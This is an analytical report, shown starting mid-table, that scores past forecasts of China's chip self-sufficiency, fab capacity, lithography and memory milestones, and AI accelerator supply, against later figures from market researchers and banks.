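| 2023 | 17.5% | 20.5% | +3.0 | 15.3% | −2.2 | 18.0% | +0.5 |
| 2024 | 18.0% | 20.7% | +2.7 | 15.7% | −2.3 | 16.3% | −1.7 |
| 2025 | 18.4% | 19.4% | +1.0 | 15.9% | −2.5 | 18.8% | +0.4 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 2.2 | | 2.3 | | 0.9 |

Overall, IC Insights' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that China's self-sufficiency rate would stay the same, and less accurate than extending the past trend. The rate rose by about half a percentage point a year. IC Insights expected 0.7 to 1.0 points, which was too high, while the no-change assumption was too low.

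I would not put much weight on this table alone. It has only three rows, two of the results are estimates, and the periods overlap, so it is closer to one test than to three. The older values in the series are also somewhat uncertain. The rate, taken from different editions, goes from 10.2% in 2010 to 12.7% in 2011 and back to 11.1% in 2012, which looks more like revisions than real swings. But these problems don't change the direction of the errors. For the dollar forecasts for 2023 and 2024 to come true, production in those years would have had to be far higher than in 2025.

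### The 23% reported for 2023

Press reports attribute a 2023 self-sufficiency rate of 23% to TechInsights, but that figure doesn't fit the series. If it belonged there, the 2019 forecast of 20.5% would be 2.5 points too low instead of 3.0 too high, and the rate would have risen 6 points in two years and then fallen almost 5 in the next two.

A real fall of that size is hard to explain. If the 2023 market was as large as the 2025 one, a 23% share would mean production of about $42 billion in 2023, which would then have had to shrink by a fifth while Chinese foundries were adding capacity. If production was already at its 2025 level, the 2023 market would have been only $146 billion. Chip sales did slump in 2023, but a slump usually reduces both production and the market, as in 2019.

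A change of definition is more likely. The 23% figure may include IC Insights' markup on foundry sales, which raises China's share by about a third and would turn 17.5% into 23%. It could also be a share of capacity. SEMI put China's share of the world's 12-inch wafer capacity at 22% in 2022 and expected 25% in 2026, and interpolating between the two gives about 23% for 2023. Both matches could be coincidences.

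TechInsights has probably also made smaller revisions. IC Insights originally put China at 36% of the world IC market in 2020, but TechInsights now gives 34%. If the whole revision was to the Chinese market, the 2020 rate was 16.9%, not 15.9%. That one-point difference is as large as the error in the 2025 forecast, so "one point off" is about as precise a description of that error as the series allows.

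### Forecasts that are still open

IC Insights' *China-Based IC Production to Represent 21.2% of China IC Market in 2026* (2022) followed a boom year in which production in China had risen 37%. It forecast production of $58.2 billion in 2026. Based on TechInsights' figures for 2025, production would have to rise 73% in one year to reach that forecast, and the market would have to rise 50%.

Omdia expects the Chinese chip market to nearly double in 2026, largely because of memory, so the dollar forecasts could come true for a reason that has little to do with China's progress. The rate could end up above or below 21.2%, because a memory boom could push it either way. The past-trend rule gives 18.7%.

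Goldman Sachs' forecast is much bolder, with domestic suppliers meeting around 37% of Chinese demand by value in 2030, up from about 14% in 2024, according to The Korea Times (2026). That is almost 4 points a year, roughly eight times the pace of the TechInsights series since 2020. The two measures differ, so the comparison doesn't prove Goldman wrong, but a forecast that far above the historical pace needs a specific reason for the acceleration. Scoring it in 2031 will require Goldman's own figure for the actual 2030 share, using the same definition.

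### Forecasts of capacity

Capacity is the number of wafers that fabs could process in a month at full speed. SEMI (2018), SEMI (2022) and SEMI (2023) forecast China's share of it. For mature nodes, the main forecasts are TrendForce's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) and IDC's *China’s Three-Way Recipe for Semiconductor Autonomy and Global Industry Impact* (2024). TechHQ's *Taiwan may hold lead in chip manufacturing, but China catching up fast* reports IDC's forecast for all nodes by location.

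| Forecaster | What it covers | Starting share | Forecast share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI, 2018 | All fab capacity | 16% (2018) | 20% (end of 2020) |
| SEMI, 2022 | 12-inch wafers | 19% (2021) | 23% (2025) |
| SEMI, 2023 | 12-inch wafers | 22% (2022) | 25% (2026) |
| TrendForce, 2023 | Mature nodes | 29% (2023) | 33% (2027) |
| IDC, 2024 | Nodes of 22 nm and above | 30% (2023) | nearly 40% (2030) |
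| IDC, via TechHQ | All nodes, by location | 27% (2023) | 29% (2027) |

SEMI's 2018 forecast is the only one whose target date has long passed, and it was probably too high. IC Insights counted less installed capacity in China than in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan in December 2020. The industry study that the European auditors used puts Japan's share at 18% for that year. If the two counts are comparable, China had less than 18%, so SEMI was at least 2 points too high on a forecast only two years ahead. SEMI's report listed 25 new fab projects in China that were "underway or planned", and planned projects are the least reliable part of such a list.

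SEMI's more recent forecasts of world capacity have been very good. In 2022 it forecast 9.2 million 12-inch wafers a month for 2025, and in 2023, 9.6 million for 2026. SemiMedia's *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028* (2025) reports a later SEMI projection of 7% growth a year to 11.1 million in 2028, which implies about 9.1 million in 2025 and 9.7 million in 2026. The earlier forecasts were within 2% of those figures. For 8-inch wafers, Li reported in *SEMI* a 2023 forecast that world capacity would exceed 7.7 million a month by 2026, with over 1.7 million of that in China. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) now puts the 2026 world total at 7.9 million.

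SEMI is checking its forecasts against the same database it uses to make them, and other firms' data can differ considerably. TrendForce (2026) expects the world's 8-inch capacity to keep shrinking until mid-2027 because TSMC and Samsung are cutting theirs, while SEMI forecasts 3% growth in 2026. The most likely explanation is that TrendForce follows foundries, while SEMI also counts companies that make their own power chips and sensors.

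China's share is harder to check than the world total, and SEMI's published numbers aren't always consistent. In the 2022 forecast, SEMI put China at 2.3 million of the world's 9.2 million wafers a month, which is 25%, but gave the share as 23%.

#### Has China already reached TrendForce's 33%?

TrendForce first expected China's share of mature-node capacity to grow by about one point a year, which would put it at 30% in 2024. TrendForce (2024) then forecast that the world's mature capacity would grow 6% in 2025 and that Chinese foundries would account for about 70% of the increase. If China had 30 of the world's 100 units of capacity in 2024, it would have 34.2 of 106 in 2025, or 32%. At that pace its share would pass 33% in 2026, a year earlier than the first forecast implied, so that forecast was probably too low.

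However, that calculation combines two forecasts. The second may cover only the ten largest mature-node foundries, judging by its description in TrendForce's *Mature Process Capacity to Grow 6% in 2025; Chinese Foundries Lead Expansion* (2024). Estimates of the 2023 starting point also differ by as much as the whole forecast gain. TrendForce gives 29%, the Federal Reserve and IDC give 30%, and Blaugher and Gordon give 33% for mature logic chips. TrendForce's forecast would appear to have come true four years early if checked against Blaugher and Gordon's figure.

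*Running on Ice* (2023), by Kleinhans, Goujon and colleagues from Rhodium Group and the Berlin think tank SNV, counts existing fabs together with those that companies have planned. Excluding memory, it gives China 1.97 million of about 6.4 million wafers a month at 20–45 nm (31%) and 3.54 million of about 10.7 million at 50–180 nm (33%). These shares are close to TrendForce's 33%, but they aren't a forecast, because the count has no date and doesn't allow for cancelled plants. The underlying SEMI data also list each fab under its most advanced node, so a plant that makes 20, 45 and 90 nm chips may count entirely as 20 nm.

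China's share of capacity across all nodes shows less sign of growth. TrendForce's *China and US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023) put China at 26% of world foundry capacity in 2023, and Yole's 2026 figure is "more than 26%". Either China's share has barely changed because other countries have added so much advanced capacity, or the two firms count differently. To reach the 29% that IDC projects for 2027, China's share would have to rise faster than these figures suggest.

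### Why capacity is easier to predict than sales or yield

A fab takes years to build, so most of the capacity a country will have in three years already exists or is under construction. When SEMI made its 2023 forecast, it was tracking 366 facilities and production lines, 258 of which were already operating. Individual plants often open late, but a delay at one has little effect on a total that covers hundreds.

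In China, subsidies have also made building less dependent on profit. IDC describes a system that mostly paid for expanding capacity and left many plants idle because they had too few orders. *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* (Wang, 2026) reports that CanSemi, a foundry in Guangzhou, was still losing money on the average wafer it sold when it applied to list its shares. A purely commercial company would probably have stopped expanding, and forecasters would have had to predict when.

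IDC says that fabs now have to win orders and use a certain share of their capacity before they get subsidies. If local governments enforce this, Chinese capacity will start to follow demand and become harder to forecast.

Sales depend on utilization and prices as well as capacity, so a capacity forecast alone can't predict them. Utilization and prices can change within months. In October 2024, TrendForce expected mature fabs to run at 75–80% of capacity in 2025, with little room to raise prices. In 2026 it put average utilization of 8-inch lines at the ten largest foundries at nearly 90%, up from around 80% in 2025, which yields about 12% more wafers from the same machines. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese foundries ran at full capacity and raised prices in the first half of 2026. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows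 gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that SMIC's revenue grew 20% in a single quarter, to more than $3 billion.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is even harder to verify. Raising it from 50% to 75% gives a fab 50% more working chips from the same number of wafers. Companies treat yield as a trade secret, and the published figures are often their own claims. Yield matters most at advanced nodes, where a fab can have plenty of wafer capacity and still produce few usable chips.

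Even an accurate capacity forecast can be a misleading guide to self-sufficiency. Yole calculates that China's foundry capacity covers 112% of domestic electronics demand, while TechInsights' figures give a self-sufficiency rate of 18% by value. SMIC's share of world foundry revenue fell from 6% in early 2024 to 5.4% in the second quarter of 2026, despite its expansion, because the most valuable orders went to TSMC. The number of chips produced is no better a guide. *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026) reports that output grew about 4.5-fold between 2015 and 2025. The self-sufficiency rate by value rose by only about 3 percentage points between 2014 and 2025.

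### What industry insiders expected in 2021

Three months after IC Insights forecast 19.4% for 2025, the consultancy Analysys Mason published *China's semiconductor ecosystem* (Gabriel and Venturelli, 2021), a survey of 48 people in and around the Chinese chip industry. It asked 22 suppliers, 20 chip customers and 6 others, such as investors, how confident they were that China would be 70% self-sufficient by 2025 in each of several types of chip.

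Forty percent of respondents were highly confident that the goal would be met for 5G phone and network chips, and 37% were for the 7 nm process. In both categories, fewer than 20% had low confidence. Respondents were most confident about memory. Advanced microcontrollers were the only category in which more than 30% had low confidence.

The 7 nm answers were badly wrong. Goldman Sachs' estimate for 2025 implies that China met about 8% of its demand for wafers at 7 nm and below. There is no equally direct figure for memory, but other estimates set an upper limit. Omdia puts memory at 29% of the Chinese chip market in 2025, which would be about $53 billion of TechInsights' $183 billion. All the ICs made in China that year, including those from foreign-owned fabs, were worth $33.6 billion. Even if all of them had been memory chips, they would have equaled only 63% of China's memory market by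 value.

Gabriel and Venturelli's own estimates were as optimistic as the survey's. They expected China to reach 75% self-sufficiency in memory within a year, though elsewhere in the paper they allow two to three years for the two main types. They gave 5G chips two to three years and advanced cloud processors three to four. Their 2020 starting point of 20% was only about 4 points above IC Insights' rate, so the error came mostly from expecting an enormous acceleration, not from an inflated baseline.

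Huawei commissioned the paper, and most respondents worked for companies with a stake in the answer. The question also encouraged optimism by asking how confident respondents were in the government's goal instead of asking for a percentage. Because "highly confident" doesn't correspond to a specific number, the survey can't show how badly calibrated the respondents were. IC Insights had published its much lower forecast in January, so respondents could have looked it up.

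## Score predictions of technical milestones

Market-research forecasts of China's self-sufficiency rate rarely miss by more than a few percentage points, because the rate moves slowly, but a prediction that China will or won't be able to make a particular chip by a particular year can be completely wrong. Most such predictions depend on what foreign companies were allowed to sell to China at the time, so this section starts with the export controls.

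### What the export controls blocked

In July 2019 the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to SMIC, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Later rules covered more of the supply chain.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | US firms need a licence to do business with Huawei |
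| July 2019 | The Dutch government cancels the EUV licence for SMIC |
| December 2020 | SMIC loses access to US items "uniquely required" for nodes of 10 nm and below |
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales to all of China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Two more US rules tighten the 2022 controls |
| December 2024 | The US bans sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and widens the equipment controls |
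| January 2026 | The US starts to review licences for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips case by case |

*Export Controls* (2024), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the US Commerce Department put its 2022 and 2023 rules into force before public comment, partly to prevent stockpiling. Allied governments moved more slowly. Officials announced restrictions on Dutch and Japanese equipment in January 2023, and these took effect that October. By then China's monthly imports of Dutch chipmaking equipment were about 3.6 times their 2022 average, based on Federal Reserve data. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) counts about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024.

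The January 2026 change went the other way. According to a legal note on JD Supra, it followed President Trump's announcement in December that he would allow the chip sales in return for a 25% fee. By 24 February Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Forecasters in 2019 or 2020 had to guess at these policy changes as well as at the engineering.

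### Three stages of a milestone

"China can make X" may mean that a laboratory or fab has produced a working example (demonstration). It may mean that a factory makes enough of them reliably enough to supply ordinary customers (volume production). Or it may mean that buyers would choose the Chinese product over an available foreign one (competitive cost).

These stages can be many years apart. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and shipped early machines to customers in 2006, but the first commercial chips made with EUV came out in 2019. Some demonstrations never lead to volume production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* discusses electron-beam machines, which draw a pattern on the wafer point by point. They can draw very fine lines but are far too slow to make AI chips in large numbers.

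Competitive cost is hard to judge in China, because buyers who can't import the best chips will accept worse or more expensive ones. A full order book there is therefore good evidence of volume but weak evidence that costs are competitive.

### 7 nm came early, 5 nm is harder to judge

Few people who doubted that China could make 7 nm chips made a forecast with a date, but US policy rested on a similar assumption. The December 2020 rule was supposed to keep SMIC from making chips at 10 nm or below by denying it items needed only for advanced production. Immersion DUV machines, which shine light through a layer of water to focus it more sharply, probably didn't fit that description because they are also used to make older chips. TSMC had already used them to make 7 nm chips in 2018.

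SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains why these machines can go so far. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is:

line width = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can collect, and k1 is a process factor that can't fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV uses 193 nm light and has an aperture of 1.35, so it can print lines no narrower than about 36 nm. TSMC's 5 nm process needs metal lines 14 nm wide that repeat every 28 nm. Instead of printing these directly, a fab can print lines that repeat every 112 nm, then deposit and etch material to turn each one into four. The printed lines are 56 nm wide, which gives a k1 of 0.39, well above the 0.25 minimum. By this reasoning, even a 5 nm process is physically possible without EUV.

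Federal Reserve data date SMIC's first 6–7 nm capacity to early 2022, less than four years after TSMC's. That date could be somewhat early, since the same data put SMIC's 8–10 nm capacity in 2018, before SMIC was selling 14 nm chips in volume. But TechInsights found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, so it was publicly known that SMIC could make such chips about a year before Huawei put one in a phone in August 2023. The phone still surprised many people in Washington. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that September that the US government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale".

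Her statement was about volume, and it proved more accurate than a flat denial would have. Huawei later sold the phone in large numbers, so SMIC was clearly making more than samples. But Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese supply of such wafers met only about 8% of demand in 2025.

Whether SMIC has even demonstrated a 5 nm process depends on whose definition of the node is used. In December 2025, TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone processor and concluded that SMIC had shrunk its 7 nm process further, but that the result was still clearly less dense than TSMC's or Samsung's 5 nm.

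Predictions about 5 nm yields are harder still to score, because SMIC doesn't publish them. There is reason to expect low yields, since every extra patterning step is another chance to ruin the chip. If a process needs 30 extra steps and each one spoils 1% of the chips, 74% survive. At 2% per step, 55% survive, and at 3%, 40%. Small improvements per step can therefore raise yields a lot, and Chinese firms do announce them. TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026) repeats a Chinese press report that a Nanjing company had cut the variation in line width across a wafer from ±2.1 nm to ±0.8 nm, which could raise yields by 5–8%. The report described this as possible progress towards 3 nm chips without EUV, but the claim covers one step of the process and is not a forecast of commercial 3 nm production.

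### "Essentially impossible"

In 2020, IC Insights judged that major progress within five years was "essentially impossible". This was right on the firm's own measure, as the self-sufficiency rate rose by less than 3 points between 2019 and 2025, although Huawei's phone makes the forecast look mistaken. IC Insights also thought that ten years would probably not be enough, which can't be scored until 2030.

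The release also contains riskier predictions. IC Insights was "extremely skeptical" that within ten years China could build a competitive memory industry that came close to meeting its needs. It noted that CXMT, which had just begun limited production of ordinary memory, had a capital budget of about $1.5 billion a year, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together spent $39.7 billion in 2019. The gap was a sensible reason for doubt, but IC Insights didn't account for how much CXMT could grow. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) describes a record year for CXMT and YMTC. The ten years end in 2030, and IC Insights could still be right to doubt that China would come close to meeting its needs, but wrong to doubt that it could build a competitive industry. It thought other kinds of chip would take Chinese companies "decades", and nobody can score that prediction for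 a long time.

In their 2019 paper on the Green Book, Kim and VerWey predicted that even if China somehow reached its 80% target by 2030, Chinese firms "almost certainly" would not be producing certain chips, such as GPUs. They put Chinese firms 5–10 years behind in GPUs. They argued that China could not train the people or build up the intellectual property in time for "fully 'Chinese'" chips, which they defined as chips that Chinese firms design, manufacture, package and test.

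By that definition, Kim and VerWey were too pessimistic. Huawei was designing its Ascend accelerators, and SMIC was manufacturing them, years before 2030. Ascend chips are AI accelerators and not GPUs, but Kim and VerWey's argument about people and patents applies equally to both. The prediction looks much better if "fully Chinese" also covers the manufacturing equipment and the memory, because SMIC's advanced lines depend on ASML equipment and Huawei doesn't say where its HBM comes from. But their definition did not include those things, and a scorer shouldn't add them afterwards.

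*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei split the Ascend 960, originally due in late 2027, into two chips and now plans to release the training version three quarters early. It also reports that Huawei admits it can't keep up with demand. The new date can be scored in early 2027, but an on-time launch wouldn't show that Huawei has many chips to sell.

### Lithography

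The most optimistic and most pessimistic predictions are both about Chinese lithography. In 2024 ASML's chief executive said China was 10 to 15 years behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. In April 2025 he said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology.

A prototype already existed by then. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in Shenzhen finished it in early 2025. Former ASML engineers on the team reverse-engineered the company's machines, and the team used parts from older ASML equipment. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip by December 2025. The government aimed for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

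The ASML chief's prediction was already wrong when he made it if he meant a prototype, but probably right if he meant a machine that a chipmaker would buy. His wording fits either meaning, though headlines about the prototype made the first look like the only one.

Optimistic forecasts did worse. *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble* (AleksandarK) reported that a different EUV system, in testing at a Huawei site in Dongguan, would begin trial production in the third quarter of 2025 and mass manufacturing in 2026. TrendForce relayed a version of the claim that put trial production in the second quarter of 2025. There is no public sign that either forecast came true. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described China's EUV effort as a prototype that had produced no chips.

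Announcements about components need the same caution. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source, said 90% of its parts were made in China, and promised commercial use in three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives its power as 15 watts. ASML's production machines needed about 250 watts to expose wafers fast enough for TSMC. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Korean engineers who see the publicity as partly an attempt to get export controls lifted and partly a way to attract funding.

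#### The Green Book's dates

The 2015 Green Book gave dates for machines as well as market shares. CSIS lists the lithography goals.

| Goal | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half of 90 nm lithography machines made in China | 2020 | Missed |
| Domestic production of immersion DUV machines | 2025 | Began in July 2026, in very small numbers |
| Domestic production of EUV machines | 2030 | Not yet due |

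The 2020 miss was large. Fang (2025), in *China Faces ‘Critical Chokepoint’ in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says*, summarises a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, which found that China had made little progress in lithography over the previous five years.

The immersion forecast can more plausibly be called a partial success. A state-backed manufacturer in Shanghai began series production in July 2026, seven months late if the deadline was the end of 2025 and about 18 months late if it was the start of that year. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) reports plans for around five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. James puts ASML's output at about 130 a year. Some critical components still come from Japan, and the machines need more validation before chipmakers can use them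 for mass production. Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026) calls this a move towards "limited commercial deployment", which seems about right.

The equity research firm Bernstein did well with a mixed forecast. According to CSIS, it predicted in September 2024 that China would probably beat its Made in China 2025 goals for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. The equipment prediction held up for lithography. Whether the design and manufacturing prediction was right depends on how one counts, as do the roadmap's own chip rates.

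#### What the forecasting crowd thought

The clearest lithography forecast, and the easiest to score, comes from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024). It asked an online crowd whether a Chinese organisation would produce immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour before 1 January 2026. Prototypes did not count, and the required speed was about half that of ASML's latest model. When the question closed in December 2024, the crowd put the chance at 37%.

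The event almost certainly didn't happen, since series production only began in July 2026. The crowd's 37% forecast has a squared error of 0.37², or 0.14, against 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The crowd correctly thought the event less likely than not, but gave it a substantial chance with 13 months left, when no Chinese immersion machine was in series production. RAND had told participants that it would not score the question, so they had less reason than usual to be careful.

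### High-bandwidth memory

During 2025, trade reports often predicted that CXMT would mass-produce HBM in 2026. It had not done so by late November, and Downing reports that no Chinese maker is producing HBM in volume yet.

*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reported on 28 October that CXMT planned to start making HBM3E, the generation before the newest, within two months. Only 20–30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production in 2027. Risk production is a small run made before the manufacturer has finished proving the process, and a company can truthfully announce it as "production".

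At a 25% yield, CXMT has to make four chips to get one that works, while SK Hynix needs about 1.4. If both spend the same on each chip they start, CXMT's cost per working chip is 2.8 times as high. That would normally be a reason to delay production, but *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) connects the decision to start to China's memory shortage and restrictions on importing equipment. CXMT may therefore reach volume production long before its costs are competitive.

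This score could change because Huawei ships HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. If a Chinese company is making it in quantity, volume production began earlier than outsiders could tell, though the forecasts that named CXMT would still have been wrong.

### Do sceptics miss the demonstration and optimists the volume?

Sceptics may underestimate China's ability to reach a milestone at all, while optimists may underestimate how long volume production takes. The predictions above mostly fit this pattern.

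| Prediction | Leaning | Stage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fully Chinese GPUs by 2030 (2019) | Sceptical | Demonstration | Wrong, on its own definition |
| SMIC can't go below 10 nm without the blocked items (implied by the 2020 rule) | Sceptical | Demonstration | Wrong by 2022 |
| No significant strides in self-sufficiency by 2025 (2020) | Sceptical | Volume | Right |
| 63% chance of no volume-capable immersion machine before 2026 (2024) | Sceptical | Volume | Right |
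| EUV trial production in 2025 | Optimistic | Demonstration | Wrong |
| EUV mass manufacturing in 2026 | Optimistic | Volume | Wrong, barring a surprise in December |
| Immersion machines by 2025 (2015) | Optimistic | Volume | 7–18 months late |
| CXMT's HBM in volume in 2026 | Optimistic | Volume | Wrong, barring a surprise in December |

Sceptics got both of their demonstration predictions wrong and both of their volume predictions right. Optimists got all three of their volume predictions and their only demonstration prediction wrong, so the guess overstates their accuracy.

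I found no dated prediction about competitive cost to put in the table, even though cost decides whether a milestone matters once foreign suppliers are allowed back. TrendForce's analysts think China's mass production of lithography machines is a matter of time and money, and that the larger challenge afterwards is whether the machines and the chips they make can compete.

Eight predictions are a small sample, and not a random one. News reports and critics keep repeating the predictions that failed, so a sceptic's correct prediction in 2015 that some obscure Chinese tool would never work would probably be missing from the table. The two sceptical predictions that failed are also closely related, since Chinese firms could hardly have made a competitive AI chip without the 7 nm process. The table is weak evidence for a general rule, but it supports asking which stage people mean when they predict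 that China will or won't "make" something, and dating each stage separately.

### Predictions still open

| Due | Prediction | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | CXMT starts HBM3E production | Reported company plan |
| End of 2026 | About five Chinese immersion machines | Reported production plan |
| Early 2027 | Training version of the Ascend 960 | Huawei |
| 2027 | About 20 immersion machines; HBM3E mass production at CXMT | Press reports |
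| 2028 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | Chinese government |
| Before 2030 | EUV machine that processes 90 wafers an hour (45%) | RAND's crowd |
| 2030 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | People close to the project |
| 2030 | Fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis |
| 2030 | No memory industry that comes close to meeting China's needs | IC Insights |
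| 2029–2031 | Commercial use of the 15-watt light source | Langdao Silex |
| Mid-2030s | Domestic immersion machines in large-scale 7 nm production | Low and colleagues |
| Late 2030s | EUV machines in large-scale production at 5 nm and below | Low and colleagues |

Some of these predictions will be harder to score than others. Patel's "pre-commercial" is the weakest wording in the list. Low and colleagues point out that ASML had machines that fit that description from 2006 to 2019, so the prediction could come true in 2030 even if commercial chips were still more than a decade away.

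Low and colleagues base their own dates on ASML's history, a single case and so a thin basis, and they discuss why China might be faster or slower. Chinese engineers know that the technology works and can study ASML's route, and the state will pay for the effort. But ASML had some of the world's best suppliers for its mirrors and lasers, while the Shenzhen team has struggled to get optics like those that Germany's Zeiss makes for ASML. Their immersion date may be too late, since news of the first Chinese series production came only five weeks after they published. However, five machines that still need validation are a long way from large-scale 7 nm production.

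The forecast most in need of revision is the 45% probability in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024). The question requires a machine that can process at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030, and it excludes prototypes. The crowd made its forecast a year before news of the Shenzhen prototype, which probably raised many people's estimates. But people close to the project expect even its first working chips around 2030, at or after the deadline for a production machine, so the news should have lowered this estimate. A probability below 10% would fit the evidence better.

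## Score the forecasts of China's AI chip supply

China's overall self-sufficiency rate changes slowly, but forecasts of the rate for AI accelerators have moved by more than 30 percentage points within months. Analysts' estimates for 2025 still differ by 25 points, even though the year is over.

### Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027

In the first half of 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that China had met 34% of its demand for AI GPUs in 2024 and forecast 82% by 2027. The bank's *AI in China* (2025), a public summary of its May research, was more cautious, describing the path to full self-sufficiency in advanced chipmaking as uncertain.

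Later that year the bank cut its forecasts of revenue from Chinese AI chips by more than half. Its forecast for 2025 fell from RMB 146 billion to RMB 58.5 billion, and its forecast for 2027 fell from RMB 286.5 billion to RMB 136 billion (Zafar, *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*). Zafar gives the figures in millions, but the bank's next note shows that they should be in billions. The bank made the cuts because of low yield, as it expected only 30% of SMIC's AI chips to work at the end of 2025.

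On 8 December 2025 Morgan Stanley raised the 2027 figure to RMB 180 billion and forecast 50% self-sufficiency for that year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Where are the opportunities for AI GPUs in China?* (2025). The bank's widely reported forecasts since then have been for 2030.

| Date of note | Target year | Forecast rate | Sales of Chinese AI chips | Chinese AI chip market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
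| First half of 2025 | 2027 | 82% | RMB 286.5 billion | about RMB 350 billion* |
| Later in 2025 | 2027 | about 38%* | RMB 136 billion | – |
| 8 December 2025 | 2027 | 50% | RMB 180 billion | RMB 360 billion* |
| 11 March 2026 | 2030 | 76% | $51 billion | $67 billion |
| 26 April 2026 | 2030 | 86% | about $58 billion* | $67 billion |
| About 1 July 2026 | 2030 | about 70% | about $64 billion* | $91 billion |

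The starred figures come from multiplying or dividing the bank's other numbers. They depend on the 82% and the RMB 286.5 billion belonging to the same forecast, which is likely because the implied market size then hardly changes between early 2025 and December. If so, Morgan Stanley revised its supply forecast but hardly changed its demand forecast. Its forecast for the 2027 rate fell from 82% to about 38%, then rose to 50%, a net drop of 32 percentage points in roughly seven months.

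Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's 2030 self-sufficiency rate in AI chips from 76% to 86%, then lowered it to about 70%. 杨's *大摩重磅报告：GPU与XPU，谁将胜出？* reports the last figure. The bank had not become more pessimistic about Chinese chipmakers, since it raised its forecast of their sales in every note. The rate fell only because it now expected a much larger market.

The April increase is harder to explain. Chan, Yu and colleagues write in *China's AI Accelerators* that they "continue to believe" in a forecast of 86%, though the bank had published 76% six weeks earlier for a market of the same size. They cite encouraging news, including tighter supplies of Nvidia chips in China and AI developers willing to use domestic ones. They also recommend shares in two Chinese AI chip designers, and the bank discloses that it seeks business from companies it covers. The 10-point difference could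 also come from definitions, since the April note refers to accelerators and the press reported the March forecast as one for GPUs.

Both rates appear to be Chinese chip companies' sales as a share of the whole Chinese market, by value. The March figures fit this, since $51 billion is 76% of $67 billion. Where the chips are made probably doesn't affect the rates. TSMC makes some chips for Iluvatar, one of the firms that Chan and colleagues recommend, and the December note describes other Chinese designers turning to TSMC. China could therefore reach 86% on this measure while still getting part of its supply from Taiwan.

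The 2030 forecast also depends heavily on growth in 2028. Index.vn reports that the bank expects Chinese capacity at 12 nm and below to reach 20,000 wafers a month in 2027 and about 42,000 in 2028. GMT8 Press' *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs* gives 2028 as the date when supply covers what the bank calls core needs. In the base case that Valley.town's *China AI GPUs* (2026) summarises, equipment shortages limit how fast SMIC can expand. If the 2028 doubling happens a year late, most of the progress towards the 2030 figure will be delayed too.

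### Was the cut an improvement?

Nobody can score the 2027 forecasts yet, but there are rough results for 2025. In a forum post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, gotodistance reports that Bernstein put sales of Chinese AI chips that year at $16 billion, or about RMB 115 billion. A forum is a weak source, but the post is consistent with press reports of Bernstein's figures. Chinese firms had 58% of the 2025 market according to the post, and Nvidia had 40% according to press reports, which leaves 2% for AMD and others.

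Morgan Stanley's original forecast for 2025 was 27% too high compared with sales of RMB 115 billion, and its revised forecast of RMB 58.5 billion was 49% too low. A separate check also suggests that the revised forecast was too low. Chinese companies shipped about 1.64 million AI chips in 2025, and Chan and colleagues list most current Chinese models at RMB 50,000 to 75,000 each, which implies sales of RMB 82–123 billion.

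The comparison may be unfair to the bank, because its forecasts may cover only chips that SMIC made, which would leave out the many Huawei chips containing TSMC silicon. Zafar describes the forecasts as SMIC's revenue, but Wallstreetcn describes the same series as revenue for Chinese AI GPUs in general. In either case, SMIC's low yield was a bad predictor of how many chips Chinese companies could sell that year.

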